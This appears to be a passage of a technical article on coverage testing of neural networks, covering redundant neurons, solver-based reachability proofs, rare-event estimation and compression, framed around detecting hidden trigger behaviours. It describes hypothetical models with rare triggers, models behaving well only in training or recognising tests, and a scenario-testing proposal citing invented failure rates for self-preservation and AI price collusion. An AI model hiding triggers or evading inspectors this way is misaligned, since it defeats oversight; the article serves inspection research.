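| Task | Parts in the network | Circuit size, sampling | Met the guarantee | Circuit size, proof | Time, proof |
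|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Position on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The search by sampling took less than a second in every case. The search by proof produced slightly larger circuits with much stronger assurance, but only for very small networks and for inputs close to a few images (three per circuit here). Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

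The second guarantee lets the parts outside the circuit take any values that they could jointly take on inputs in the region. Establishing it took up to 90 minutes per circuit. Suppose A and B are both copies of *f*, and a circuit for "A or B" lists only A. On an input where *f* is 0, B may take its value from an input where *f* is 1, which makes the output wrong. The circuit must therefore include both copies if *f* takes both values in the region. Under the first guarantee, with the excluded copy fixed at 0, either copy would be enough.

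Redundancy also undermines Hadad and colleagues' strongest result about minimality. Their search removes one part at a time, so it can stop at a circuit that still contains a group of parts that could be removed together, such as the two neurons that cancel. They prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also prove that adding parts never does so when the circuit check combines both guarantees and two conditions hold. The region that supplies the replacement values must contain the region being tested, and any values that two groups of parts can take separately must also be able to occur together.

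Exact copies violate the second condition, because A can be 0 and B can be 1, but never on the same input. The search may still find a circuit with nothing left to remove, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

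## Can an inspector tell an impossible state from one that has not occurred yet?

Two neurons that have matched in every test may be copies or may differ on some rare input that triggers a hidden behaviour. The coverage report lists the same missing states in both cases.

Consider two small networks that screen payments. Each receives an amount *n*, a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, and a reference code *c*, a whole number from 0 to 999. Each contains two ReLU neurons, which are on when these totals are positive:

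| | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | *n* − 10 | 1000*n* + *c* − 10,999 |
| Network 2 | *n* − 10 | 1000*n* + *c* − 10,998 |

Neuron A is on when the payment is above $10. In Network 1, neuron B makes the same test in a roundabout way, with a total of at least 1 for an $11 payment and at most 0 for a $10 payment. In Network 2, B also turns on for a $10 payment with code 999. Suppose a later part of each network releases a payment unscreened whenever B is on and A is off. Network 1 can never release a payment this way, but Network 2 does so for one input in 100,000.

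A tester who runs the same 10,000 random payments through both networks has a 90% chance of missing that input. If the tester misses it, the two records are identical, with both neurons off for about 1,000 payments and both on for about 9,000. Coverage of the pair's joint states is 50% for both networks. Turning A off by hand during a $50 payment doesn't distinguish the networks either, because both release the money.

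### What sampling can establish

If a state has probability *p*, the chance that *N* independent samples all miss it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who has not seen the state in *N* samples can therefore say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 3/*N*.

For 10,000 payments, the limit is 3 in 10,000. The trigger in Network 2 is 30 times rarer than that, so the record fits both networks equally well. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) likewise points out that *n* samples provide almost no information about behaviour much rarer than 1 in *n*. A longer record may not be very reassuring if the system is heavily used. After a million samples with no occurrences, the limit is 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 occurrences in a billion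 uses.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the company issues no payment with code 999 until after the tests. More tests on real payments would lower the limit but could never reveal the trigger. The limit would no longer apply once the code came into use.

The number of samples needed for joint coverage grows very quickly with the number of gates. With a million samples, Jermyn's multi-gate prior would allow groups of up to 19 gates. Such a group has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 states, so each state gets an average of 1.91 samples if all are equally likely. The chance of missing a particular state is about e^(−1.91), or 15%. The table repeats this calculation for other group sizes.

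| Gates in the group | Listed states | Average samples per state | Share unseen by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 977 | 0% |
| 17 | 131,072 | 7.6 | 0.05% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 3.8 | 2.2% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 1.9 | 14.8% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.95 | 38.5% |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 0.03 | 97.1% |

With 19 gates, about 78,000 states would be missing even though all of them are reachable. The tester would need about 8.5 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing every state.

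Sampling finds the most states when all states are equally likely. If the 19 gates are independent but each is on for only 10% of inputs, a million samples would miss about 96% of the states. If each gate is on for half of inputs and two of them are duplicates, only 50% of the states are impossible. Rare states can therefore easily lower a coverage score more than redundancy does.

### Asking a solver whether two neurons can differ

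A solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, or proves that there are none. Software testers use such proofs to remove infeasible goals, and an inspector can use them on neurons. To find out whether B can be on while A is off in Network 1, the inspector enters these conditions:

- *n* is between 1 and 100, and *c* is between 0 and 999
- *n* − 10 ≤ 0, so A is off
- 1000*n* + *c* − 10,999 > 0, so B is on

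The second condition limits *n* to 10, and *c* is at most 999, so B's total is at most 10,000 + 999 − 10,999 = 0. This contradicts the third condition, so no allowed input produces the state. For Network 2, the same steps give a maximum of 1, and the solver returns the input that reaches it, a $10 payment with code 999.

The inspector must also check whether A can be on while B is off. If *n* is a whole number above 10, it is at least 11, so B's total in Network 1 is at least 1 and this state is impossible too. But unless the inspector adds the constraint that payments are whole numbers, the solver will report a payment of $10.50 with code 0, which turns on A but not B.

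Neurons in later layers are harder to analyse because their inputs depend on whether earlier neurons are on. Suppose neurons A and B both compute ReLU(*x*), where *x* is between −1 and 1, and a later neuron D is on when A − B is positive. D never turns on, because A and B are always equal. But a method that calculates a range for each value separately, like the forward analysis of programs, finds only that A − B is between −1 and 1, so it can't rule out that D turns on.

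Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If *x* is 0 or less, A and B are both 0. If *x* is positive, they both equal *x*. Their difference is 0 in both cases, so D never turns on. But each ReLU neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers, which are solvers built for neural networks, are designed to avoid most of these splits. They calculate bounds that preserve some of the links between neurons, and split a neuron only when the bounds are too loose to give an answer.

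The way a network is written therefore affects how hard it is to verify. If a neuron's total *z* is always positive, a verifier needn't split it into cases. But *z* also equals *t* + ReLU(*z* − *t*) − ReLU(*t* − *z*) for any number *t*. Replacing the neuron with the two ReLU neurons in this formula leaves the network's answers unchanged but can force the verifier to consider extra cases. The Relusplitter test problems use equivalent networks of this general kind, which are harder to verify than the originals.

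### How hard the question can get

The general problem, called *reachability*, is to determine whether any allowed input to a network produces an output within specified limits. An inspector can also test hidden neurons this way by removing the layers after them and treating the neurons as outputs.

Reachability is the problem of deciding whether any allowed input makes a network produce a specified output. For ReLU networks, it is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed input checks it quickly, but no known method quickly finds such an input, or rules one out, in every case. A method that did would also quickly solve many other hard problems. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and traced the difficulty to the number of ReLU neurons. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extended the result to networks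 in which every neuron is a ReLU.

The difficulty arises because ReLU neurons can represent logic puzzles. Suppose a puzzle asks for true/false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. A network can take each value as a number x between 0 and 1, and check that x is either 0 or 1 by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between. More neurons check the conditions. The network can then reach a certain output if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

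Questions about circuits can be harder still. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse the search for a circuit of limited size that gives the same answer as the full network. This problem is NP-complete if the circuit only has to match the network on a single input, and belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder if it has to match on all inputs. They suggest that this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a set of examples can fail on other inputs.

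Adolfi and colleagues also study whether the network's answer survives the removal of any *k* neurons from a chosen set. This is hard to determine in general, even for one input, but manageable if the set is small. A computer can try all of the roughly one million subsets of 20 neurons. Passing this test on one input doesn't prove that the neurons are redundant, because removing an idle trigger also changes nothing until an input that would activate it arrives.

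### What current verifiers can handle

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and many real problems are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on standard problems. The table gives results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. "Refuted" means the verifier found an input that breaks the property.

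| Problems | Largest network (parameters) | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to photographs, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Generated road images | 68 million | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| Hidden counterexamples | 1.7 million | 14 | 45 | 60 |
| Small changes to pictures, vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Logic puzzles written as networks | 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

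VGG16 is a large network, but each proof about it covers only small changes to one photograph. To call a state unreachable, an inspector needs a proof that covers every allowed input. The road-image networks take only five input numbers, so their size is less of an obstacle to such a proof.

The vision transformers are the closest in design to language models, but Llama-2-7B has roughly 90,000 times as many parameters. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems. The developers of α,β-CROWN designed this set and left out problems for which they could find a counterexample, so it may not expose a verifier that reports false proofs.

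The problems with hidden counterexamples are closer to an inspector's task. Their designers planted inputs that break the property but are hard to find by ordinary search. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that searches by following gradients, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a state is impossible, unless the searcher also shows that the method finds planted examples.

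Verifiers can make mistakes too. α,β-CROWN got one of the 60 hidden-counterexample problems wrong, and NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, got eight wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. They also warn that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Two neurons that match in theory might therefore differ when a total is very close to the threshold.

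### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

When an inspector cannot prove whether a state is possible, they may still be able to estimate how likely it is. *Importance sampling* does this by testing rare inputs more often than they normally occur, then correcting the result for the difference. In Network 2, a tester could use code 999 for half of the payments instead of 1 in 1,000. About 1 in 200 payments would then trigger the release. Since the code appears 500 times as often as it should, the tester counts each release as 1/500 of a release. The estimate is 1/200 × 1/500 = 1/100,000, which is correct.

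The tester needs some idea of which inputs to favour. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find them automatically. They tested their methods on small language models by estimating how often a model gives a particular token the highest probability. The inputs were random strings of tokens in eight styles, such as Python code and Spanish. They chose tokens that came out on top for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs, a rate they had measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs.

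The next table converts their average squared errors into typical factors. A factor of 5 means an estimate is typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the best single number | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Recombining activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, each token chosen separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, tokens chosen together | 6 | 6 | 5 |

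Single guesses stand in for ordinary sampling, which would almost never produce any of these tokens. Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough, and the largest model had only four layers. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which an inspector wouldn't normally have.

The recombination method doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. It divides the activations near the end of the model into two parts, then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes the two parts are independent, and redundancy can break this assumption. Wu and Hilton choose uncorrelated parts, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. Suppose A is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and B is always A². Their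 correlation is 0, yet A = 0 with B = 1 is impossible. Recombining values from different inputs would give that state a probability of 2/9.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling and recombination tend to err in opposite directions. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of 0, which an inspector could mistake for impossibility. Recombination tended to overestimate. Their method works through a series of easier steps, much as a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six stages that each have a 1 in 10 chance. It was less biased than recombination, and more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models when errors in both directions counted about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination could score better.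 An inspector looking for a hidden behaviour may well prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton worked, has since tried to make such estimates without running any inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a statistical description of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. (This is Wilson Wu; Hilton's earlier co-author is Gabriel Wu.) On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes beat sampling by a factor of over 100 for the same amount of computation. Its advantage grew as events became rarer.

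These networks had random weights, and training may make the task harder. The method uses approximations that work well when neurons are only weakly related to each other, as they usually are with random weights. Close copies in a trained network would be strongly related, so the approximations could be much less accurate.

Even a good probability estimate can't always distinguish an impossible state from an extremely rare one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit string. It isn't feasible to search for an input that produces a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for that string's probability. The estimate would be the same even if no allowed input produced the string.

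For a model that behaves well only in training, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a range of inputs broad enough to give some weight to anything the model might meet after release. In the payment example, this range would include code 999 even if no customer had used it yet. The estimate would then not depend on the training data alone, but the inspector would still have to describe the range.

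### Why a reason is worth more than a long record

*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes deductive reasoning, which starts from a system's structure, from inductive reasoning, which generalises from observed cases. The 10,000 payments give an inductive argument that A and B always match, and the calculation of B's largest total gives a deductive one.

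The calculation covers inputs that nobody has tried, and it shows what the result depends on. In Network 1, B can't be on without A because codes stop at 999. If the company introduced longer codes, a $10 payment with code 1000 would turn on B alone, and the network would release the payment unscreened. An inspector who knew that the result depended on the code limit could predict this, but a record of matching neurons, however long, would give no warning.

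A structural argument can still be badly wrong if it ignores dependence. Wu illustrates this by estimating the number of valid Sudoku grids. A grid has 27 rules, one for each row, column and box. Treating the rules as independent gives an estimate of about 0.00003 grids, which suggests that there are none, but the true number is about 7 × 10²¹. Wu also acknowledges that inductive arguments, especially those with a statistical guarantee, are often more convincing than deductive ones.

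An inspector should therefore remove a state from the coverage list only after proving it impossible, as chip testers do. Even then, full coverage does not rule out hidden behaviour, since unwanted behaviour may use parts that are exercised all the time.

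## Does it help to remove the redundancy or to count something else?

Proving states impossible one at a time is slow, and a large network has far too many states to check that way. An inspector could instead change the model so that fewer impossible states exist, or count something that duplication affects less.

### Merging exact copies

Suppose two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming weights and offsets, so both output *h* on every input. If a neuron in the next layer gives them weights *u* and *v*, it receives:

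*uh* + *vh* = (*u* + *v*)*h*

We can therefore delete the second neuron and change the first one's outgoing weight to *u* + *v*. If we adjust the weights this way for every neuron that takes input from the pair, the network gives the same output as before on every input. The states in which the copies differ no longer exist, because only one copy is left.

We can also merge two ReLU neurons if one's total is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. In the earlier network of four neurons that all read *x*, B's total is *x* − 2 and D's is 2*x* − 4, so D always outputs twice as much as B. We can therefore add twice D's outgoing weight to B's and remove D. This reduces the number of patterns to count from 16 to 8. Inputs still produce four of them and the other four are geometrically impossible, so achievable coverage rises from 25% to only 50%.

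Merging also doesn't help when two ReLU neurons have opposite totals, *z* and −*z*. They are never on together, but each varies where the other outputs 0, so neither can replace the other. Neurons with opposite totals can merge if they use the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function, because reversing the sign of the total only reverses the sign of the output. For networks with one hidden layer of such neurons, *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives a fast algorithm that finds the smallest network with exactly the same outputs.

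Copies in one layer can create copies in the next, even when the incoming weights differ. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are copies, and two later neurons take input only from them. One uses weights of 1 and 3, and the other uses 2 and 2. Both receive four times the shared value, so they are copies too if their offsets match. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) gives an algorithm that finds such cases. It first groups the neurons in each layer by offset and activation function. It then splits any group whose members receive different total weights from some group in the previous layer, and finally merges the neurons in each remaining group.

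Exact copies are probably rare in trained networks. Farrugia-Roberts points out that a network with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of containing a neuron that can be removed without changing the network's outputs, although training doesn't choose weights at random. Prabhakar also expects exact merging to achieve little in many networks.

### Removing neurons that never switch

Researchers have removed more neurons by looking for ones that are always off or always on. An always-off ReLU neuron always outputs zero, so they can remove it without changing the result. An always-on one passes its total through unchanged. If that total is a weighted sum of the totals of other always-on neurons, researchers can remove the neuron and adjust the outgoing weights of the others to compensate.

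In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) used a solver to find such neurons in networks that classify handwritten digits. The allowed inputs were all images with pixel values from 0 to 1, including random noise. The networks had two hidden layers, and some were trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The table shows the average share of hidden neurons removed.

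| Neurons per layer | No penalty | Mild penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 8.3% | 22% |
| 50 | 0% | 15.1% | 29.4% |
| 100 | 0% | 14.9% | 30.8% |

In the largest networks, the mild penalty raised accuracy from 98.00% to 98.14%, while the strong one lowered it to 97.14%.

A year later, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) published a faster method in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*. They first run the network on the training data and list every neuron that was never on and every neuron that was never off, which is effectively a single-unit coverage report. A solver then searches for an input that produces as many of these missing states as possible, removes them from the list, and repeats the search until it proves that no allowed input can produce any that remain.

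This worked on networks with up to five hidden layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800. In sufficiently large digit classifiers, the team could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections, and the networks were still as accurate as those trained without a penalty. In networks trained on a set of small colour photographs, they removed up to 56% of the connections. Without the penalty, they could again remove almost nothing.

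Serra and colleagues also tried skipping the solver and treating a neuron as constant if it never changed between active and inactive on the training data. This marked 32% to 42% of the neurons as constant, depending on the set of pictures. About 1% of the marked neurons then changed state on the test pictures. An inspector would most want to keep these neurons, because they change state only on unfamiliar inputs. The real share may be higher, because the test pictures were only a sample and came from the same collection as the training pictures.

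Both solver-based methods remove the impossible states of single neurons, but neither merges two copies of a neuron that both switch on and off. An inspector would still need the merging rule to remove the impossible states that arise because two neurons always agree.

A simpler check needs no solver but finds very little. A neuron can never turn off if its inputs can't be negative and it has no negative weights or offset. Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, looked for such neurons in 61 small networks trained on different tasks. They found 18 neurons with only positive weights and offsets, but none passed the check because all 18 were in the first layer, where inputs can be negative. A solver can also recognise neurons whose negative weights are never large enough to turn them off.

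Restricting the allowed inputs makes many more neurons constant. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) restricts them to slightly altered versions of one picture at a time. The reduced networks were 10.6 times smaller on average, and the largest shrank from 286,820 ReLU neurons to about 7,200. This helped a verifier prove more properties in less time. But each reduced network is valid only near its own picture. A neuron deleted for one picture may well switch on for another, so these reductions can't justify removing a state from a coverage list that covers all inputs.

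### Merging near-copies

Near-copies are more common than exact copies, but merging them changes what the network calculates. Suppose D's total in the small network is 2*x* − 4.2 instead of 2*x* − 4. If we replace D with twice B, the error is 0 up to *x* = 2, rises to 0.2 at *x* = 2.1 and stays there. Subtracting 0.2 in the next layer removes the error for inputs of 2.1 or more but introduces one for inputs of 2 or less.

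Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, accept such errors to get a simpler network. They merge two neurons if their outputs have a correlation of at least 0.99 on a sample of inputs and their on/off states differ on at most 5% of those inputs. (Every pair meets the second condition as printed, because the formula only requires both outputs to be at least 0, which is always true of ReLU neurons.) They then adjust the next layer to cancel the average error. They also shift the offsets of neurons that are nearly always on or nearly always off, so that those neurons stop switching.

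The test networks had two inputs and five layers of 25 neurons. Simplifying them reduced the average number of on/off patterns that inputs could produce by 16%, from 6,717 to 5,670, but raised the average error from 0.023 to 0.101. The aim was to speed up searches for the input that gives the best output, and the average search time fell from 147 seconds to 52 seconds, including the time spent simplifying the network.

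The patterns that disappeared were all reachable. Merging near-copies can delete states that some input produces, whereas merging exact copies deletes only impossible ones. In the payment example, the on/off states of neurons A and B in Network 2 differ on only one input, the $10 payment that goes through unscreened. Their outputs have a correlation above 0.999, so the method would merge them. The smaller network could then never release a payment this way.

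That is good if the company releases the smaller network, because merging has removed the trigger. But if the company releases the original and the inspector examined only the smaller one, the inspector has missed the trigger.

One way to avoid this mistake is to track the error. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) replaces a group of neurons that have similar outputs with a single constant, and passes the range of possible errors on to the next layer. A proof about the smaller network then also holds for the original. However, wide error ranges can make a true property impossible to prove.

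The ranges can widen very quickly. Prabhakar derives a limit on how much merging near-copies can change the output. For a network with five layers of 100 ReLU neurons and weights no larger than 0.1, the limit is about 168,000 times the error that merging can introduce in one layer. The actual change would usually be much smaller, but the limit is too loose to provide useful assurance.

Deciding which near-copies to merge is also hard. If three neurons have incoming weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and we tolerate differences of up to 0.2, we can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three. In a large network, each choice affects others. A closely related problem is to decide whether small changes to the weights could make a network equivalent to one with at most a given number of neurons. Farrugia-Roberts proved that this problem is NP-complete.

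### What the copies were doing

Even an exact merge can make a network less robust to failures. Suppose two copies each supply half of a value. If one fails, the next layer still gets the other half, but once we merge them, a single failure loses the whole value. The backup heads in GPT-2 small give similar protection.

Noisy copies, like those Doimo and colleagues found, can also make a network more accurate. If their noise is independent, averaging four copies halves the noise, so removing three of them would double it.

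Copies may also make a network easier to change. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) studies ways to change a network's weights without changing its outputs. If two neurons are copies, we can gradually move the second's outgoing weight to the first. The second then has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can change freely until it detects something new. The paper leaves open how much this matters in ordinary training.

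An inspector can keep these benefits by merging the exact copies in a duplicate of the model and leaving the released model unchanged. The two models give the same outputs on every allowed input, so anything proved about the outputs of one is true of the other. This doesn't extend to hardware faults, which could damage just one of the copies in the released model and put that model in a state the merged version doesn't have.

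### Counting groups of neurons or learned features

The inspector can also leave the model as it is and shorten the list. The simplest way is to put highly correlated neurons into groups and count each group as one part. A thousand neurons that form 500 pairs of copies would then count as 500 parts, with no impossible states caused by duplication. (NLC, which also uses relationships between neurons, doesn't do this, so copies still change the score.)

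Grouping has the same weakness as merging near-copies, and with grouping the trigger always stays in the released model. A and B in Network 2 would form one group, so the coverage report would have no entry for the state that releases the payment. Lowering the correlation cutoff hides more states.

Another option is to count the *features* learned by a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active on any input. Each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron activations. If A and B are copies, their outputs always rise and fall together, so one feature can represent both. Researchers also hope that features are easier to understand than neurons, which would help an inspector judge whether a missing combination makes sense.

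However, the autoencoder can create redundancy of its own. A common way to keep few features active is to penalise the sum of their activations. A single feature with an activation of 1 then incurs the same penalty as two identical features with activations of 0.5, so the penalty does not discourage the duplicate. The two identical features are always active together or inactive together, so half of their joint states are impossible. If the penalty instead depends on the number of active features, it is higher for using both copies than for using one. The autoencoder may then use one copy on some inputs and the other on the rest, so the state in which both are active may never occur.

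Some features also never activate. If 100 features out of 1,000 can't activate, tests can turn on at most 90% of them. Such a feature is easier to deal with than a silent neuron, because it belongs to the measuring tool and deleting it doesn't change the model. But the inspector usually knows only that the feature was silent on a sample of inputs.

Sparsity rules out many joint states even without duplicates or silent features. Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active on every input. With ten features and exactly two active, only 45 of the 1,024 on/off patterns are possible. In larger autoencoders, most pairs of features are also rarely active together. If 50 of 10,000 features are active at a time and all combinations are equally likely, a given pair is active together on about 1 input in 41,000. A tester would need about 122,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

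The most serious problem for safety is that the autoencoder learns from recorded activations. If a neuron turns on only after the model's release, it is inactive in the recordings, so nothing in training pushes the autoencoder to learn a feature for it. Tests could then activate every feature without testing the trigger. Jermyn's embeddings have the same weakness.

### Counting situations

A third option is to ignore the model's internals and count the situations in which someone has tested it. A 2026 post on the Foretellix CTO Blog proposes this for alignment. Foretellix tests self-driving cars, and engineers already use the method for that work under the name *coverage-driven verification*.

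The tester chooses some dimensions, such as the model's role, the kind of temptation it faces and how severe the consequences are, and lists possible values for each. Each pair of values from two different dimensions forms a *bucket*. The tester runs many simulations in each bucket, choosing values for the other dimensions at random, and records how often the model misbehaves. Six dimensions with five values each give 375 buckets, compared with 15,625 combinations of all six.

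The post illustrates this with invented results:

| Role | Temptation | Failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chief executive | Profit | 0.5% | 23% |
| AI assistant | Self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |
| AI researcher | Reputation | 5.2% | 95% |

Coverage here is the number of runs divided by the number planned. The first row has the fewest failures but also the weakest evidence. If the plan was 1,000 runs, the tester has seen about one failure in 230 runs. If the true failure rate were 1%, the tester would still see one failure or none about a third of the time.

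When a bucket has too many failures, the developer varies the failing simulations to find out how far the problem extends, then writes training stories that cover the whole area. The tester repeats the runs after further training, in case it has undone the improvement. People also revise the list of dimensions as they discover situations nobody had thought of, such as two AI-run businesses quietly agreeing on prices.

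A commenter on the post objects that this would add little if developers rely on giving a model good character, since executives don't become more ethical through experience. The author replies that the tests are meant to show where character training worked and where it didn't, not to improve the model's character, and that a developer who relies on character has fewer explicit rules to check.

The proposal has no results yet. A note to readers on the Effective Altruism Forum calls it "A methodology import argument, not a result" and describes the case for alignment as reasoning by analogy. The person who wrote the note also writes the Foretellix CTO Blog, has spent years promoting the method and has a commercial interest in its spread.

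Duplicating neurons doesn't change this kind of coverage, because the model behaves the same in every bucket. But the list of situations can also contain impossible combinations. If one dimension is the number of AI agents and another is the temptation, the list may pair a single agent with the temptation to fix prices with another agent. A simulator can also link two dimensions by accident. If it always makes human replies slow when oversight is weak, no run will combine weak oversight with fast replies, even though a real company could have both. People can often tell whether a combination is impossible or just missing from the simulator by thinking about what the words mean, which they can't do with two unlabelled neurons.

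The drawback is that a full set of buckets gives no direct information about the model's internals. If the dimensions for the payment network were the size of the payment and the customer's country, testers could fill every bucket without trying a $10 payment with code 999. The post acknowledges that the method is much weaker against a model that is already deceptive and can recognise a test. It is better suited to finding where a mostly well-behaved model goes wrong.

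The last column of the table gives the main cost or limit of each remedy.

| Remedy | Effect on impossible states | Risk of discarding a real gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge exact copies | Removes those caused by the copies | None | Quick, but exact copies are rare |
| Remove neurons proved constant | Removes those caused by these neurons | None for the inputs that the proof covers | Slow, and practical only for small networks or few inputs |
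| Merge near-copies | Removes some, along with some reachable states | High if the original model is released, unless the inspector tracks the error | Quick, but changes the outputs |
| Group correlated neurons | Takes them off the list | High when neurons differ only on rare inputs | Quick |
| Count learned features | Removes some and can add others | High for triggers absent from the recordings | Requires training another network |
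| Count situations | Avoids those inside the model, but some situations may be impossible | High for triggers outside the chosen dimensions | Requires realistic simulations and ways to detect misbehaviour |
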